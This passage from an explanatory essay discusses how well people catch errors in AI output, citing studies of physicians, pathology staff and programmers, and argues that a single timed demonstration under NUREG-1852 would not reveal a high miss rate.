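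The indications criterion is harder to meet when the error is an omission, because no instrument shows that a plan lacks a step. Analysts can choose the right readings in advance for a valve and a known set of cables, but not for every mistake a language model might make.

Training, at least general instruction about AI, is a weaker remedy. In a trial summarized by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases with ChatGPT available. About 70 percent consulted it. Those who got answers with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those who got correct answers.

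Skill in the task itself seems to help more. The more experienced pathology staff relied less on the AI. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of silent defects, compared with 17 percent for beginners, although those groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Feedback on specific misses, as in the second round of the programming experiment, also looks promising.

A demonstration can stop a plant from crediting a poor reviewer, but it can't make the reviewer better at finding errors. If reviewers missed 61 percent of planted errors, the plant would have good reason to refuse credit, however quickly they worked. But NUREG-1852 initially accepts a single timed success, which would not reveal that miss rate. The usual remedies for a failed fire demonstration, such as a shorter route or more time available, would do little to lower the rate.
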